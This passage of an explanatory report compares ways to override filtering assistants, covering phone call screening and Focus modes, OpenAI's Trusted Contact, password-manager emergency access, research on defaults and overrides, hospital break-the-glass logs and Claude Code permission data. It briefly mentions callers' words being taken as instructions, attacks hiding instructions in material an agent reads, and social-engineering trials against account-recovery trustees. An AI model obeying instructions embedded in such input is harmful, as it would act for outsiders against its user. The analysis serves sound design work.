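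Apple ranks rules above estimates but doesn't say which rule applies when two conflict. For example, the recipient might allow his sister but silence the app she uses to message him. Both are specific choices, so under Apple's wording both should always prevail.

The latest release doesn't appear to have changed any of this. Engadget's *How Focus mode has changed in iOS 27* lists a resizable Focus button and new ways to build automations around a Focus, including one that starts when the user goes into Sleep.

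### Assistants that answer the phone

With call screening, an honest stranger can get through without being on anyone's list, because the phone may ring if they answer the assistant's question well.

Google doesn't screen calls from saved contacts, and tells users to save any number they don't want screened. This makes the address book a list of people whose calls go straight through, although hardly anyone compiled it for that purpose. A plumber whose number was saved three years ago can skip screening, while a new school nurse whose number isn't saved has to explain why she is calling.

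While Google's assistant questions a caller, the recipient gets only a silent notification. If he's awake, he can open a live transcript and step in. When he screens a call by hand, he can tap a button that makes the assistant ask, "Do you need to get hold of them urgently?" He can ask people in his address book a similar question, so he can check whether a friend who calls during a meeting needs him urgently. A salesman can still lie about the urgency, but the phone keeps a transcript of what he said.

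Google offers automatic call screening on Pixel phones in the United States. The user turns it on and picks a protection level, which determines whether it screens suspected spam, possibly faked numbers or first-time callers. Pixel owners in nine other countries, including the UK and Japan, can start screening manually when a call comes in. Google warns that screened calls aren't forwarded. If a patient forwards his calls to his sister and then turns on automatic screening, the hospital's calls might not reach her.

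Financial Express' *Google November 2026 Pixel Drop* (2026) reports that Google has begun to give Pixel 11 owners in the United States a newer version of the assistant, which holds longer, back-and-forth conversations with unknown callers while the user watches the transcript. A longer conversation gives the software more information about the call, but a busy coordinator may hang up before it ends.

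The iOS 26 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes three settings for unknown numbers. With "Never", the phone rings as usual. With "Ask Reason for Calling", it rings after the caller gives a name and a reason. "Silence" sends the call to voicemail. iGeeksBlog's *How to Use Call Screening on iPhone in iOS 26* says that screening is off until the user turns it on. Apple also says Siri speaks to callers in the phone's default language, so if a Polish patient in London uses his phone in Polish, Siri would question the hospital in Polish.

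Samsung's call screening is also off by default, and it requires a Galaxy phone with Android 16 and version 8.5 or later of One UI, Samsung's interface. The user can have the phone screen unknown callers automatically, or tap a button when a call arrives and decide from the transcript whether to answer. Samsung warns that conversations and summaries appear on the screen even when the phone is locked, so anyone who picks it up could read, for example, why a hospital was calling.

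Screening and silencing are separate settings, so a phone may still silence a caller who gives a good answer to the screening prompt if it is in a Focus that lets only five people ring.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

The phone features help an outsider reach the recipient, whereas with Trusted Contact, OpenAI contacts an outsider because of something the user typed. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 7 May 2026 as an optional feature for adults, extending an alert that parents could already receive about a teenager's linked account.

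The user first names one person in the settings, who must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. That person gets an invitation explaining the role, and the arrangement takes effect only if they accept within a week. If they decline, the user can ask someone else.

From then on, if OpenAI's automated monitoring flags a conversation as a sign of serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify his contact. It encourages him to get in touch with that person himself and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that it may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, by text or in the app. The message gives the general reason for concern and asks the contact to check in, but includes no transcript or details of the chat.

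The announcement describes the trigger as talk of self-harm, while OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* refers more narrowly to suicide. According to the help page, OpenAI won't send the conversation for human review under this feature or notify the contact unless the user has received the warning.

The user therefore finds out before his contact does, but OpenAI does not describe a button for refusing the notice at that point. He can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. Neither document specifies whether removing the contact after the warning would stop a review already under way.

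The contact receives one very private fact about the user, which the user agreed in advance to let OpenAI share. They gain no power over ChatGPT and can't read the chats, change a setting or give the assistant an instruction.

The trusted contact still has to reach the user. Someone who gets such a notice at two in the morning will probably call, and the user's phone may be in a Sleep Focus. OpenAI describes no connection between its list and the phone's, so the user would be wise to give the same friend Emergency Bypass.

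OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that a notice may be wrong about how the user feels. It calls serious cases rare but gives no figures for notices sent, mistaken notices or reviews finished within the hour. The announcement quotes the head of the American Psychological Association as saying that social connection is protective. That is a reason to try the feature, but it isn't evidence that a notice from ChatGPT leads to a helpful conversation.

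### Waiting periods

Some password managers give an outsider far more power but build in a delay. In Bitwarden, for example, an account owner can name an emergency contact and choose a waiting period of one to 90 days. When the contact asks for access, Bitwarden emails the owner, who can approve or refuse. If the owner does neither before the period ends, the contact gets access. The owner decides beforehand whether the contact can read the stored passwords or take over the account by setting a new master password.

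This is an objection model, since it treats silence as consent. That makes sense if an owner who ignores a request for two weeks is probably ill or dead, but it works badly if he is on a long walk without a signal. A longer wait protects the walker but delays a family that needs to pay a sick man's rent.

A waiting period would not work for a kidney offer, but it could suit wider rights over a filtering assistant, which rarely need to be used so quickly. If the recipient's sister wanted to read his held messages or change whose calls get through, a two-day delay would let him refuse her, or someone pretending to be her. Like Trusted Contact, Bitwarden warns the user, but it also gives him time to refuse.

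### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Who grants it | What triggers it | What it unlocks | Default | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed people (Apple) | Recipient, for each Focus | The person calls or writes | A normal alert | Recipient picks the names | Remove the name |
| Emergency Bypass (Apple) | Recipient, for each contact | The contact calls or texts | Sound on a silenced phone | Recipient turns it on | Turn it off for that contact |
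| Repeated calls (Apple) | Recipient, for all callers | Second call within 3 minutes | Ringing | An option in each Focus | Turn it off for everyone |
| Repeat callers (Android) | Recipient, for all callers | Second call within 15 minutes | Ringing | May vary by phone | Turn it off for everyone |
| Notify Anyway (Apple) | Recipient, by sharing his Focus status | Sender taps a button | An alert for that message | Depends on whether he shares his status | Stop sharing, with everyone or one person |
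| Intelligent Breakthrough and Silencing (Apple) | Recipient, for each Focus | AI classes a notification as important | An alert | Optional, but always on in Reduce Interruptions | Turn it off or use another Focus |
| Call Reason (Google, beta) | Recipient, for flagged calls | Caller marks the call urgent | A label, and ringing in Do Not Disturb if he opts in | Label on; recipient chooses whether it can interrupt | Turn it off in the phone app |
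| Call Screen (Google) | Recipient | Unknown caller's answer, unless classed as spam | Ringing, with the answer on screen | User turns on automatic screening | Change the protection level or turn it off |
| Call Screening (Apple) | Recipient | Unknown caller gives a name and reason | Ringing, with the answer on screen | Off | Choose "Never" or "Silence" |
| Call screening (Samsung) | Recipient | Unknown caller speaks to the assistant | A transcript from which he can decide to answer | Off | Turn it off |
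| Trusted Contact (OpenAI) | User, and the contact must accept | Automated flag, then human review | A short notice to the contact | Off | Either person ends it |
| Emergency access (Bitwarden) | Account owner | Contact's request, then the owner's silence | Passwords or the whole account | Off | Refuse the request or remove the contact |

A phone left on its default settings will mostly ring, because most of the silencing features are also optional. The person at risk of missing an urgent call is someone who turns on Do Not Disturb or sends unknown callers to voicemail, which takes a few seconds, but never visits the separate menus for making exceptions.

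The main ways for a stranger with a real emergency to get through are calling again and answering a screening question. Neither requires money or an account, so the objection to attention bonds does not apply, but both depend on the recipient's phone settings.

The phone features also do little to hold anyone accountable. Call Reason leaves a label in the call history and Google's screening leaves a transcript, so the recipient can see afterwards what the caller claimed. None of the features requires the person who used an override to justify it later, whereas break-the-glass access in hospitals does.

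### Whose instructions an AI model should follow

Nothing a caller says can change an iPhone's three-minute rule, but an assistant built on a large language model processes what callers say and might treat their words as instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that set out whose instructions their models should follow. These documents describe intended behaviour, which the models don't always achieve, and they don't apply to the screening software of Apple, Google or Samsung.

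The December 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's root rules first, followed by system-level rules, the app developer's instructions and the user's instructions. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default. If an email contains the words "deliver this at once", the model should treat them as information about the email and decide what to do based on the instructions it has from OpenAI, the developer and the user.

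A live call is harder because the ranking solves the single-role problem that Chen and colleagues describe only if the developer tells the model whether the caller or the user is speaking.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), and then to users. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else as information. The constitution also lets an operator give different users authority over different matters, which a filtering assistant needs. For example, an operator could let the recipient's sister get a call through to him without letting her read his calendar.

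Both documents address danger to life mainly through what the model should tell people. Under the constitution, Claude should by default point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, regardless of the operator's instructions. The Model Spec tells OpenAI's models to mention the danger if they find specific evidence that someone may soon suffer physical harm, and to suggest emergency services where appropriate. OpenAI's models should not take other steps, such as contacting the authorities, unless instructed to. Trusted Contact is compatible with this restriction because the user has agreed to it beforehand and human reviewers decide whether to send the notice.

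Neither document gives an outsider the right to make the recipient's phone ring. The passer-by who reaches his assistant isn't clearly a user, so the constitution's rule about emergency services may not cover her. Claude should still consider the wellbeing of both the passer-by and his mother, and would probably tell the passer-by to call an ambulance. Whether it should also wake him depends largely on the instructions he or the app's developer gave it beforehand.

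## Experiments on defaults, overrides and trusted helpers

Many recipients will never give an assistant any instructions, so its defaults will determine whether a passer-by's second call rings or a brother's text waits until morning. The most useful experiments come from other fields, such as exam forecasting and password recovery, and each applies only partly to assistants.

### How far a default moves people

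*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each study compared an opt-out version of a choice, in which people got an option unless they declined it, with an opt-in version, in which they got it only if they asked.

The opt-out version raised take-up by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 sets of results with a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was about 27 percentage points. If 40% of phone owners would switch on ringing for repeated calls when it is off by default, an effect of that size would mean that about 67% would have it on when it is on by default.

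The effect varied widely around the average. The default clearly raised take-up in 46 of the 58 sets of results, made no clear difference in ten and lowered it in two. Chance explains only about 2% of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on purchases and probably smaller ones on environmental choices, but most of the variation remains unexplained, so a designer can't use the 27-point average to predict the effect of a default in call screening.

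Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate each study on three reasons its default might work. People may take the default as a recommendation, they may feel that they already have the default option and would be giving it up, or they may want to avoid the effort of changing it. Defaults tended to have larger effects in studies with higher ratings for the first two reasons, but not in studies with higher ratings for effort.

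That is surprising, because effort seems the obvious reason people leave their phone settings alone. However, few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast them with Chile, where people could once decline organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement. Changing a setting four menus deep takes an amount of effort somewhere between the two.

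Phones also differ from a typical study, where participants at least see the choice. Suppose that only 10% of phone owners ever open the menu for repeated calls, and that switching the default from off to on raises the share of them who let those calls ring by 27 points. The default also determines the setting for the other 90%, so the switch would raise the share of all phones that ring for repeated calls by about 93 points.

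Defaults may also matter more when people are in a hurry. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which the default had a trivial advantage or none when people took longer to decide. Someone setting up a new phone usually wants to finish the questions quickly, so a default may influence them more than it would if they took their time.

These findings don't show which default is right. The meta-analysis measured which options people ended up with, and a setting that saves a kidney patient may only annoy a nurse who sleeps during the day. It also left out comparisons with a forced choice, so it doesn't show whether a designer should drop the default and ask every new owner who may wake them.

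### The dispute over nudges

A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications on many kinds of nudge and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. That figure is too high if researchers were more likely to publish studies in which the nudge worked.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the figure by averaging over several models of how results go missing. The overall effect fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the data supported an effect and no effect about equally. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for these nudges was 0.23, and the evidence favoured an effect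 by about three to one.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that an average means little when the studies are so different. This applies equally to both averages, 0.04 and 0.43. In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier's team agreed that the issue was important. They had already conceded in their original letter that some nudges might work even if the average effect is zero.

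Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a later re-analysis, disputes the correction. In the data, 91% of the results were positive. The corrections assume that true effects spread evenly around their average, so an average near zero implies that a great many nudges backfired and that nobody published those results. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. The post's own estimate is 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This estimate covers only positive results, which excludes any nudge that backfired, and the post is not peer-reviewed.

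The argument continues. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached another negative conclusion after adjusting for publication bias, this time about climate behaviour.

None of these re-estimates isolates defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues' own check suggested that eight results were missing and that adding them would raise the effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They advise caution because such checks can mislead when results vary this much. The 27-point figure could well be too high.

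The dispute is about whether a default sways people who are making a choice, so it matters less for a setting that hardly anyone opens. In the phone example, the default would determine the setting for the 90% who never saw the menu, even if it had no effect on those who did.

### The power to overrule a forecast

A recipient who opens the settings may want to correct the assistant without switching it off. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily when they can change its answers.

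In the first experiment, 288 people at a university laboratory predicted how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model's predictions instead of their own, but the researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to take its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20.

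The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the model's predictions. Of those who couldn't change them, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those limited to 5 and 68% of those limited to 2. The model was typically off by 17.5 percentiles, so an adjustment of 2 was very small.

People may be happier to use a system and still not make better decisions. In the third experiment, 818 people online made two rounds of ten predictions. In the first round, the researchers assigned each person a method, and those who had to accept the model's predictions made smaller errors than those who could change them freely. In the second round, participants chose which method to use.

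| Method chosen in the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model, with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model alone | 18.2 |
| The model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| The participant's own judgement | 24.5 |

These groups picked their own methods, so they may have differed in other ways. But among people who had used the model alone in the first round, the researchers offered limited adjustments to half and unlimited adjustments to the other half. Those offered limited adjustments made smaller errors.

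Being able to make adjustments therefore helped because it persuaded people to use a model that performed better than they did. The adjustments themselves helped little, and the unlimited ones did harm.

This doesn't mean that a phone should restrict its owner to small corrections. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, whereas a recipient often has information that his assistant lacks, such as that his mother went into hospital yesterday. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may improve a forecast when the forecaster has such information. But participants learned after the first round how wrong they had been. A recipient seldom finds out that a message was wrongly held, so he is less likely to notice that his corrections are making things worse.

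The result with two percentiles should also make buyers wary. A company could add a slider that barely changes which calls get through, and customers might accept the filter almost as readily as if they had a real override. Satisfaction surveys wouldn't reveal the difference, but counting wrongly held and wrongly delivered messages with and without the slider would.

People want some control over human predictions as well as algorithmic ones. In a further study of 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants use another person's predictions. Being able to adjust the predictions by 5 percentiles raised the share who did so from 21% to 41%, and the share who used the algorithm from 46% to 69%. People might want the same power over a human secretary.

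In all these experiments the person using the forecast held the override, so they can't show whether people would accept a filter more readily if someone they trust, such as a sister, could overrule it. The forecasting model also produced only numbers, while a current assistant can explain itself or argue. The 2026 experiment on permission policies for AI agents is closer to present software, but the user again held the override. Usage records from coding agents are also more recent, but they can't show how the same people would have treated an agent they couldn't interrupt.

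### Notifications in batches

An assistant that holds messages may do some good even if the recipient never overrules it. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested this with 237 smartphone owners in India. For two weeks, an app delivered each participant's notifications on a randomly assigned schedule: as usual, every hour, three times a day or never. Each evening, the researchers asked participants how the day had gone. They could still open any app to check for messages, but they couldn't change the schedule.

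The table compares each group with people who got their notifications as usual. The figures are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means less of the feeling.

| | Every hour | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling interrupted | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.74 |
| Inattention | −0.16 | −0.65 | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.12 | −0.56 | +0.07 |
| Anxiety | +0.19 | +0.17 | +0.56 |
| Fear of missing important notifications | +0.40 | +0.68 | +0.53 |

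Delivering notifications three times a day worked best. People on that schedule also unlocked their phones about a third less often than people with ordinary notifications, and felt more in control of them. According to one sentence in the paper, their stress rose, but this looks like a mistake, because the abstract and table both show it falling. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, the researchers' summary of the trial, also describes people as less stressed.

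Delivering notifications in hourly batches did little except make people feel less interrupted. People who got no notifications felt the least interrupted, but they were no more attentive than people with ordinary notifications and were clearly more anxious. An assistant that silences nearly everything could likewise leave its user constantly worried about what it isn't showing him.

Fitz and colleagues suggest that being unable to change the schedule may have added to participants' anxiety. They mention an earlier study in which people silenced their own phones, could undo this at any time and became more attentive. This is only weak evidence for giving recipients an easy override, because the two studies differed in other ways and the trial by Fitz and colleagues didn't compare a fixed schedule with an adjustable one.

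The trial also had no group whose named contacts could get through between deliveries. Even the people who did best, with three batches a day, were more afraid of missing something important. An exception for a sister or a school might reduce that fear without bringing back the other interruptions. A researcher could test this by giving such an exception to half of the people who get three batches a day.

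The trial can't be used to measure the harm done by wrongly held messages, because the researchers measured feelings and phone use but didn't count messages that people saw too late. Deliveries came at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, so an urgent message sent at 3 am would have waited six hours unless the recipient opened the app. Few participants can have had an emergency in only two weeks.

There are other reasons for caution. Four in five participants were men, and many worked in information technology. The researchers left out another 108 people who didn't complete enough of the daily surveys, although people on the new schedules were as likely to finish as the others. They also compared the groups on 28 measures without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

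### Friends who vouch for a user

A recipient who gives his sister an override right is relying on her judgement as well as the software. A fraudster who can't get past the assistant may try to persuade her to help. *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know* (Schechter, Egelman and Reeder, 2009) tested how well friends resist such requests, using a system for people who had lost their Microsoft account password.

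The user named four trustees beforehand. If he got locked out, he phoned or visited them, and a trustee who recognised him could get a code from a website and pass it on. He needed three codes to get back in. Before giving out a code, the website asked the trustee why she wanted it, warned her if her answer suggested fraud, and made her type her name under a promise.

The researchers first tested the system on real users, offering gift cards to the fastest. They invited 43 people, of whom 30 opened the instructions and 19 reached at least one trustee. Seventeen of those 19 (89%) collected all three codes. Eight of the 17 took less than 100 minutes, and 12 finished within a day. These times are fast enough for recovering a lost password but far too slow for responding to a kidney offer, although an override that needs only one contact would take less time.

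Next, the researchers simulated an email attack by a stranger. Fifteen people opened new accounts in their own names, as an impostor could have done, and wrote to friends they might choose as trustees. Dan Kaminsky, a well-known security researcher, helped write the messages. Among the 89 friends whose responses the researchers could classify, four gave away a code or enough information to get one. Another 52 contacted the supposed sender in some other way, usually by phone, and the remaining 33 apparently ignored the email or never saw it.

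In the third test, nine pairs of people close to each other, mostly couples and old friends, took turns phoning each other's trustees to try to get a code. They succeeded in 19 of 42 calls (45%). Callers who knew the trustee succeeded in 14 of 25 calls, compared with 5 of 17 for those who didn't, but with so few calls the difference could be chance.

Only five of the 42 trustees refused to help. Another 14 were willing but couldn't get a code, and four found the request too confusing. The impostors might have succeeded even more often if the website had been easier to use.

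Friends' attacks succeeded about ten times as often as strangers' attacks, but the friends used the phone and the strangers used email. The tests therefore can't separate the effect of knowing someone from the effect of talking to them. A stranger on the phone might have succeeded more than 4% of the time, particularly now that software can imitate a familiar voice.

Requiring more trustees to agree makes an impostor much less likely to succeed. Suppose that each of four trustees has a 45% chance of giving a code to a close impostor, whatever the others do. The impostor would then get at least one code 91% of the time, at least two 61% of the time and at least three 24% of the time. The real chance of getting several would probably be lower, because the system emailed the remaining trustees after the first code and encouraged them to call the user. Requiring more codes would have blocked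 few honest users, since 18 of the 19 who reached a trustee collected two codes and 17 collected three.

One named contact should be enough for a right that only makes the phone ring, because a mistake there does little harm. If the user's family wants to read his held messages or change his settings, the assistant could require two named contacts to agree, and it could tell the other contacts about the request.

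Asking helpers for a reason protects users less than it seems to. One of the forged emails told the trustee to say she was talking to the user by phone, because that answer "gets you through the fastest". That answer also let her skip the page of fraud warnings. A caller who wants a sister to wake her brother could coach her in the same way, so if the assistant asks her whether the matter is urgent, her answer will partly depend on how persuasive the caller was.

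The users also forgot whom they had chosen. They had named their trustees between March and May, and in September 13 of the 18 who obtained at least two codes had to ask for the list, even though asking added two hours to their time in the contest. A recipient who sets up an override and never needs it may likewise forget who holds it, and by then that person could be a former partner or a colleague he no longer trusts. An assistant could show him the list once or twice a year and ask whether it is still right.

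The researchers didn't tell the trustees about their role in advance, because they feared the trustees would ask questions, discover that the system was a prototype and behave differently. Schechter and colleagues suggest that a real service should ask trustees to accept the role first, as OpenAI now does with Trusted Contact. This would reveal wrong addresses, which had locked one participant out, and let the user explain what a genuine request would look like. But an emailed invitation leaves a record, so someone who breaks into the sister's inbox could learn that her brother's phone will ring for her.

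## Records of how often people use overrides

An override right can last for years, far longer than any of these experiments. The best records of how people use one over time come from hospitals, which have offered break-the-glass access for at least two decades, and from AI agents that write software. The users in these records are mostly at work, and none is trying to reach a sleeping relative, so the records are better evidence about habits than about how often a relative would call.

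### When exceptions become routine

Hospital software normally uses a person's role to decide which patient records they can open. Patients' needs don't always fit those roles, so hospitals also need break-the-glass access, which lets staff override the restrictions. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, which proposes a health card that patients carry, lists the usual conditions for this access as a stated justification, automatic logging and later review.

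In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exceptions to its access controls. They concluded that staff used these overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

According to Rostad and Edsberg, the log of exceptions was too large to check for misuse, and many staff had picked a ready-made reason or written one that explained nothing. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated the work of reviewing exceptions and found that a large hospital couldn't check them all, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) write in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* that emergency access produces so much data that it is hard to tell by hand which uses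 were legitimate. A hospital can therefore meet the first two conditions by collecting and storing a reason for every access, even if nobody reads the reasons.

The informative reasons were still useful because they showed what staff needed for their ordinary work but couldn't get without an exception. A later doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that access rules should follow the process of care. For example, a referral could give a specialist access to the patient's records, so she would no longer have to declare an emergency each time.

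The same applies to a filtering assistant. If a recipient's sister overrides it every Thursday evening, 52 times a year, to say that she is outside in the car, he needs a rule that lets her calls through then. That would leave the override for emergencies.

### Genetic reports in Porto

*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, gives fuller figures from São João Hospital in Porto. Portuguese law lets only certain specialists see patients' genetic information, so the hospital drew up a list of authorised staff. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open a genetic report saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences. They could then give up, or go ahead after choosing or writing a reason.

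| | Before the warning (18 months) | With the warning (44 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports stored | 2,875 | 7,774 |
| Attempts by authorised staff | 159 | 567 |
| Attempts by other staff | 842 | 5,608 |
| Successful attempts by other staff | 842 | 3,071 |
| Successful attempts by other staff, per month | 47 | 70 |

Staff who were not on the list gave up 45% of the time after seeing the warning. They still opened more reports per month than before, but the hospital also had 2.7 times as many reports. Per stored report, their attempts stayed about level, while their successful attempts fell by about 45%. This comparison is rough because the number of reports grew throughout both periods.

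The warning may also have put off fewer people than the 45% suggests. In 93% of the cases where someone gave up, they closed the browser instead of pressing the button marked "I don't want to see this report". Ferreira and colleagues suspect that some of them took the warning for an error and tried again, in which case the same person would be counted as both a refusal and a success.

Of those who went ahead, 40% selected urgency as their reason and 27% selected that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. The other 33% wrote their own reason, and just over half of them said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. The list of authorised staff was probably too short, because a doctor should not need an emergency procedure to read the result of a test she ordered.

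The three people who used the procedure most each gave the same reason almost every time. The first selected urgency for 134 of 137 accesses, the second claimed to belong to the authorised group for all 131, and the third wrote for 124 of 126 that they had asked for the test. Some of these claims may well have been true, but a reviewer can't pick out a real emergency when the same person has declared 133 others. Six answers were blank, although the system was supposed to require a reason.

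Ferreira and colleagues recommend finding out whether heavy users like these three need the access for their work and, if so, changing the access policy. They don't conclude that the three were snooping. They also ask whether anyone was checking the justifications and, if so, who, which suggests that even people close to the system didn't know.

### Looking for misuse

If nobody can read the whole log, software can choose which parts to read. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) tried this at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam. It divided the hospital's users into subgroups, profiled how each person and subgroup used break-the-glass access, and measured how far each person differed from their peers. Experts at the hospital thought the profiles gave meaningful insights and made suspicious behaviour easier to investigate. Their opinion is encouraging, but it doesn't show how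 much misuse the method found or missed.

Comparing people with their peers can also mislead in a hospital like the one Rostad and Edsberg studied. If nearly everyone on a ward opens records they shouldn't, someone who does the same looks normal. A nurse with an unusual job may look suspicious just for doing that job properly.

Five named contacts are too few to compare with one another, but a recipient's assistant could compare each contact's use of the override with that person's past use. If his brother normally uses it once a month and then uses it five times in one night, there may be a family crisis, or someone may have stolen his brother's phone. The assistant shouldn't block the calls, since the override is meant for crises. It could tell the recipient that the pattern is unusual before he answers, and he could ask the caller something a thief wouldn't know.

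### Dismissed warnings

Doctors override prescribing software when they dismiss a warning, such as one about a drug interaction, and prescribe the drug anyway. A high dismissal rate may mean that the software gives too many useless warnings or, as people often assume, that the doctors are careless.

Suppose a doctor sees 100 warnings, 10 of which matter, and dismisses 90. She may have dismissed only the 90 that didn't matter, or she may have dismissed nine in ten without reading them, in which case she probably ignored nine of the ten that mattered. The dismissal rate is 90% either way, so a hospital has to check a sample of dismissals against the patients' notes to find out which happened.

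Even a careful doctor may become careless if 90 of every 100 warnings are useless, so getting doctors to take more care depends partly on improving the warnings. The same is true for users of an assistant that keeps asking them to confirm things.

### Approving and interrupting an AI agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), the agent asked by default before every file change and shell command. Users could instead approve everything automatically and interrupt the agent if they didn't like what it was doing.

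Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users approved all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. This rose to more than 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions of experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

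These figures are consistent because approving and interrupting are different ways of overseeing an agent. Under a confirmation model, the user decides on each action before it happens, and the agent waits if he is away from his desk. He rarely has to interrupt because he can refuse the next step. Under an objection model, the agent keeps running unless the user notices a problem and stops it in time, so he interrupts more even if he is paying less attention overall.

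The rise in interruptions among experienced users is weak evidence that they were supervising well. Anthropic takes it as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but many interruptions had nothing to do with preventing harm. In the breakdown that The Decoder reproduces, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, stepped in when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and had enough help to continue alone in 7%. The Decoder also points out that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

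The comparison between new and experienced users is also limited to people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that manual approval was the default, so some users may have switched it off only because they had found the setting.

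Interrupting works well for code partly because most coding mistakes can be undone. Anthropic had its own model classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its public service, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An assistant that held a kidney offer until morning would be taking an irreversible action, and the sleeping patient couldn't interrupt it.

The agent can also stop on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A filtering assistant could similarly ask the caller another question when it is unsure, since the user may be asleep but the caller is certainly awake.

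### What happens after fifty prompts

Newer figures from Anthropic make manual approval look much worse. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. As with the doctor's warnings, this doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through the session, Anthropic changed one ordinary permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

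Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands. In this mode, separate software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and allowed only six that a tester had rejected.

The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, because they worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product and was announcing a new default. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's records of real use. Among sessions that its safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic didn't assign these users to modes at random, and a model graded the harm.

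In his blog post about Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people can't safely approve actions every few steps, but notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, especially about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

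The drop from 17% to 5% suggests a risk in designing overrides that repeatedly ask for confirmation. If an assistant asks a named contact "Is this urgent?" before putting through each call, by the fiftieth call she'll probably press "yes" without reading the question. The recipient would also tire of confirming every held message.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Part of this gap must exist because a plan can be wrong in many ways without being dangerous. But the gap also suggests that a recipient may think harder when occasionally asked who can wake him than when prompted for each call.

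### Permissions that nobody takes back

Users tired of permission prompts can write a standing rule. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program in practice lets it do almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point told the agent not to ask again about shell commands or used a mode that skips the permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

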